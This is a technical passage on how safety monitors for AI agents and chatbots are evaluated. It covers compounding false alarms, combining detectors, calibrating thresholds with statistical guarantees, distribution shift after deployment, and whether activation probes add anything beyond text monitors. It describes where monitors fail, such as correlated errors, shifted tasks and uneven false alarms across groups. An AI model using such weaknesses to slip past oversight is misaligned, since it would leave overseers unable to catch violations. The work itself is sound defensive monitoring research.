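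If a monitor has n independent opportunities to misfire on a harmless case, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this gives:

| Opportunities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

The rule G ¬pay forbids ever asking for payment, so a misfire of the pay detector on any token causes a false alarm. Suppose the detector misfires on 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent. The monitor would then stop a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the detector could misfire on only about one token in 19,500. De Negri and colleagues put the limit at roughly one token in 10,000 for the shorter responses in their test, also assuming independent errors.

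Real errors are rarely independent. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the error rate per case can lie anywhere between p and n × p (or 100%, if that is lower). The low end applies when all the errors fall in the same few cases. For the pay detector, the range is 0.1% to 100%, so its error rate per token is almost useless for predicting how many replies it would stop.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how false alarms accumulate over an episode with a real probe. An agent built on Qwen3-32B holds a secret it must not share, and another agent spends up to 20 rounds asking for it. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a linear probe predicts whether that output will leak the secret. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs. On new episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of outputs in episodes where the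 agent never leaked the secret. Those episodes had a median of 23 outputs, so about 69% of them would contain a flag if the errors were independent. The actual figure was 59%. The errors clustered, but not nearly enough to make the probe usable for stopping an agent. With a stricter threshold, the probe stopped only 2 of the 51 harmless episodes, but caught just 10 of the 38 leaking ones.

When violations are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If 1 conversation in 1,000 breaks a rule, a monitor that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations will raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 conversations, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

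### Requiring two detectors or several hits

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before raising an alarm. The table applies this to the pay detector, again with a 0.1% error rate and 1,000 harmless tokens:

| The alarm requires | False alarms if errors are independent | If they are related | Assumed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| one detection | 63% | 28% | errors come in runs of three tokens |
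| three detections anywhere | 8% | 28% | errors come in runs of three tokens |
| three detections in a row | 0.0001% | 28% | errors come in runs of three tokens |
| two detectors at the same token | 0.1% | 39% | the second detector repeats half of the first one's errors |

If errors are independent, requiring three hits greatly reduces false alarms. But as with the tolerant formulas, it doesn't help if one misread phrase always sets off the detector on three tokens. Smoothing the scores can make this worse by spreading one error over several tokens. Requiring more evidence also increases missed cases. If two detectors each catch 80% of payment requests and their misses are independent, requiring both to fire catches only 64%.

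The measured results are less encouraging than the figures in the independent column. Patel and Wang (2024), in *Activation Monitoring*, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a reason to combine them. Raghav tried combining them to detect leaks, allowing the monitor to stop at most one harmless episode in twenty. The best pairing of the probe with a text monitor caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone, with a stricter threshold, caught 10. The text monitors missed most of the leaks at such a low false alarm rate, so requiring both to agree discarded correct detections.

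Requiring longer runs of flags did not help much either. De Negri and colleagues compared alarms after 1, 16 and 64 consecutive flags, lowering the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 5%. With the basic probe on Mistral-7B, the median first alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began when the alarm required one flag and 114 tokens when it required 64.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

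A company can measure false alarms over whole conversations instead of multiplying error rates for individual tokens. For G ¬pay, it records the highest pay score in each harmless conversation. The monitor raises a false alarm exactly when that score exceeds the threshold, so the company doesn't need to know how errors at different tokens are related. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for scores from separate verifier models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*.

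The alternative is to divide the permitted error rate among the steps, which is safe but stricter than necessary. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this method with using the highest score, on models that produce an output by removing noise step by step. With a limit of 20%, the actual false alarm rate was 7% to 8% when dividing the rate and 17% to 20% when using the highest score. Both methods caught every memorised output, but using the highest score allowed earlier decisions.

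If the threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded conversations exceed it, the true false alarm rate can still be above 5%, because the recorded conversations are a sample and may happen to have unusually low scores. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this method 1,000 times in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and the true false alarm rate was above 5% in about half of the runs.

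To guard against this, the company can use the highest score among all n harmless conversations as the threshold. The threshold is too low only if more than 5% of all harmless conversations would score above it. For that to happen, every one of the n conversations must have come from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^n. The company wants this to be no more than 5%:

- 0.95^58 = 0.0510, which is slightly too high
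- 0.95^59 = 0.0485, which is low enough

A 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless conversations. A 10% limit requires 29, and a 1% limit requires 299. With more conversations, the company can set a lower threshold, which catches more violations. For the 5% limit, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases and at the 12th-highest with 372. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for any of these limits, so Gao reports no detection rate for the activation monitor there, although its AUROC was 0.874.

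Schirmer and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee, that the false alarm rate is at most 5% on average over possible calibration samples. This needs only 19 conversations, because a new harmless conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them. But a single sample of 19 has up to a 38% chance (0.95^19) of giving a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 5%. A company that calibrates once and then runs the monitor for a year should prefer the stronger guarantee.

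Neither guarantee covers missed cases. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both sets of harmful conversations. They caught nearly all the harmful outputs where the verifier had been trained for that task, but less than 80% where it was a general safety classifier.

### What breaks the guarantee after deployment

The calculation assumes that the calibration conversations are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as those the monitor will be used on. On AgentDojo, Gao had 100 harmless calibration cases, and the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate at the 10% threshold was 8.9%. The activation monitor then gave false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks evidently differed from the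 calibration tasks, although the agent, monitor and type of attack were the same. GAVEL's false alarm rate likewise rose from 0% on its own harmless dialogues to 8.8% on a public collection.

Setting the threshold on the probe's training data also loses the guarantee. When Raghav set a strict threshold this way, the monitor stopped 29% of harmless test episodes instead of about 5%. Related cases are also a problem, because 59 conversations that follow the same template count as far fewer than 59 independent ones, and 59 tokens from one conversation count as one case. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) monitors each token as a model writes, and its signal at each token depends on earlier ones. It therefore measures and reports the false alarm rate and does not claim the theoretical bound.

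The false alarm limit also holds only on average over all users. On AgentDojo, the text monitor's false alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. A company could meet its overall limit while repeatedly interrupting one group of customers. If the company updates the model, the activations change, so it has to recalibrate the monitor on fresh conversations.

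### Whether activations contain anything extra

There is a general argument that activations can't tell a monitor more than the text does. Let O be everything the model has read so far, A its activations, and Y the event to predict, such as a leak. With fixed weights, A = f(O), so anyone who knows O and the weights can compute A. Gao writes the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

which means that once O is known, A gives no further information about Y. Any alarm rule based on activations is also a rule based on text, namely "run the model on this text and apply the probe". The best possible text monitor is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

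The argument holds only if O is complete. If the text monitor can't see the system prompt or the model's private reasoning, activations may reveal something about them. The argument also assumes that the text monitor has unlimited computation, including enough to run a copy of the model. A real text classifier is much more limited, and information in the text may be hard for it to extract. Reading that information from activations can take less computation, because the model has already done most of the processing. On Gao's AgentDojo system, capturing one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.07% delay for eight at once. The text monitor needed three forecasts from a model with 14 billion parameters.

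The benefit of monitoring activations varies. In Raghav's test, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a general text monitor that had no training on leaks. But a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.96 when trained on the same labelled examples as the probe, so most of the probe's advantage over the text monitor came from the labels. The probe still caught somewhat more leaks than the word classifier at the same flag rate, so the gain from activations was small but may have been real.

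De Negri and colleagues trained small additions to the layers below the probe. These additions can make existing information easier for a linear probe to read, but they can't add any. On the model Apertus-8B, the share of flagged tokens among the last 256 before a loop rose from 19% to 52%, though many of the new flags came much earlier in the response. On Mistral-7B, most first alarms still came after the loop had started, perhaps because the earlier text contained no clear warning.

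### What a formula-based monitor would have to report

Gao lists eight things that a claim about an alarm must specify. For the health chatbot's rule against asking for payment after danger, G(danger → G ¬pay), they could look like this:

| Item | For the payment rule |
|---|---|
| Target | the chatbot really asks for payment after the user seemed at risk, as judged by people reading the text |
| Observability | a text monitor may read the whole conversation so far, including the system prompt |
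| Identity | conversations with the same user, or from the same template, stay on one side of the split between calibration and test |
| Timing | the verdict comes before the user sees the token |
| Unit | one conversation, however many tokens it has |
| Comparator | the same formula, with labels from a text classifier |
| Calibration | at least 59 independent harmless conversations for a 5% limit at 95% confidence |
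| Cost | delay per token, time to review an alarm, and harmless replies that the monitor stopped |

If a formula over activations outperforms a single text classifier, the improvement could come from the formula or the activations. Running the same formula over text labels distinguishes these explanations. The last item is the hardest to fill in, and Gao's audit did not measure the burden of reviews or wrongly blocked actions.

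A formula with two detectors has two thresholds, but the guarantee applies to only one. The margins of signal temporal logic make it possible to combine the detectors' scores into one score with one threshold, c. Each pair of a danger score and a pay score at the same or a later token gets the lower of its two scores as its value. The conversation's score is the highest of these values. It exceeds c exactly when danger scores above c at some token and pay scores above c at that token or later, which is when the formula fails. The monitor only has to store the highest danger score and the highest combined value so far. The company can then calibrate c on 59 harmless conversations, and the guarantee covers the whole formula. If the two detectors use different scales, the company must first adjust them using other data.

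Measuring how often the monitor misses violations requires a separate sample of conversations that break the rule. If the monitor catches all of 29 independent conversations of this kind, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 10% of such violations. If it misses even one of the 29, we can't make that claim.
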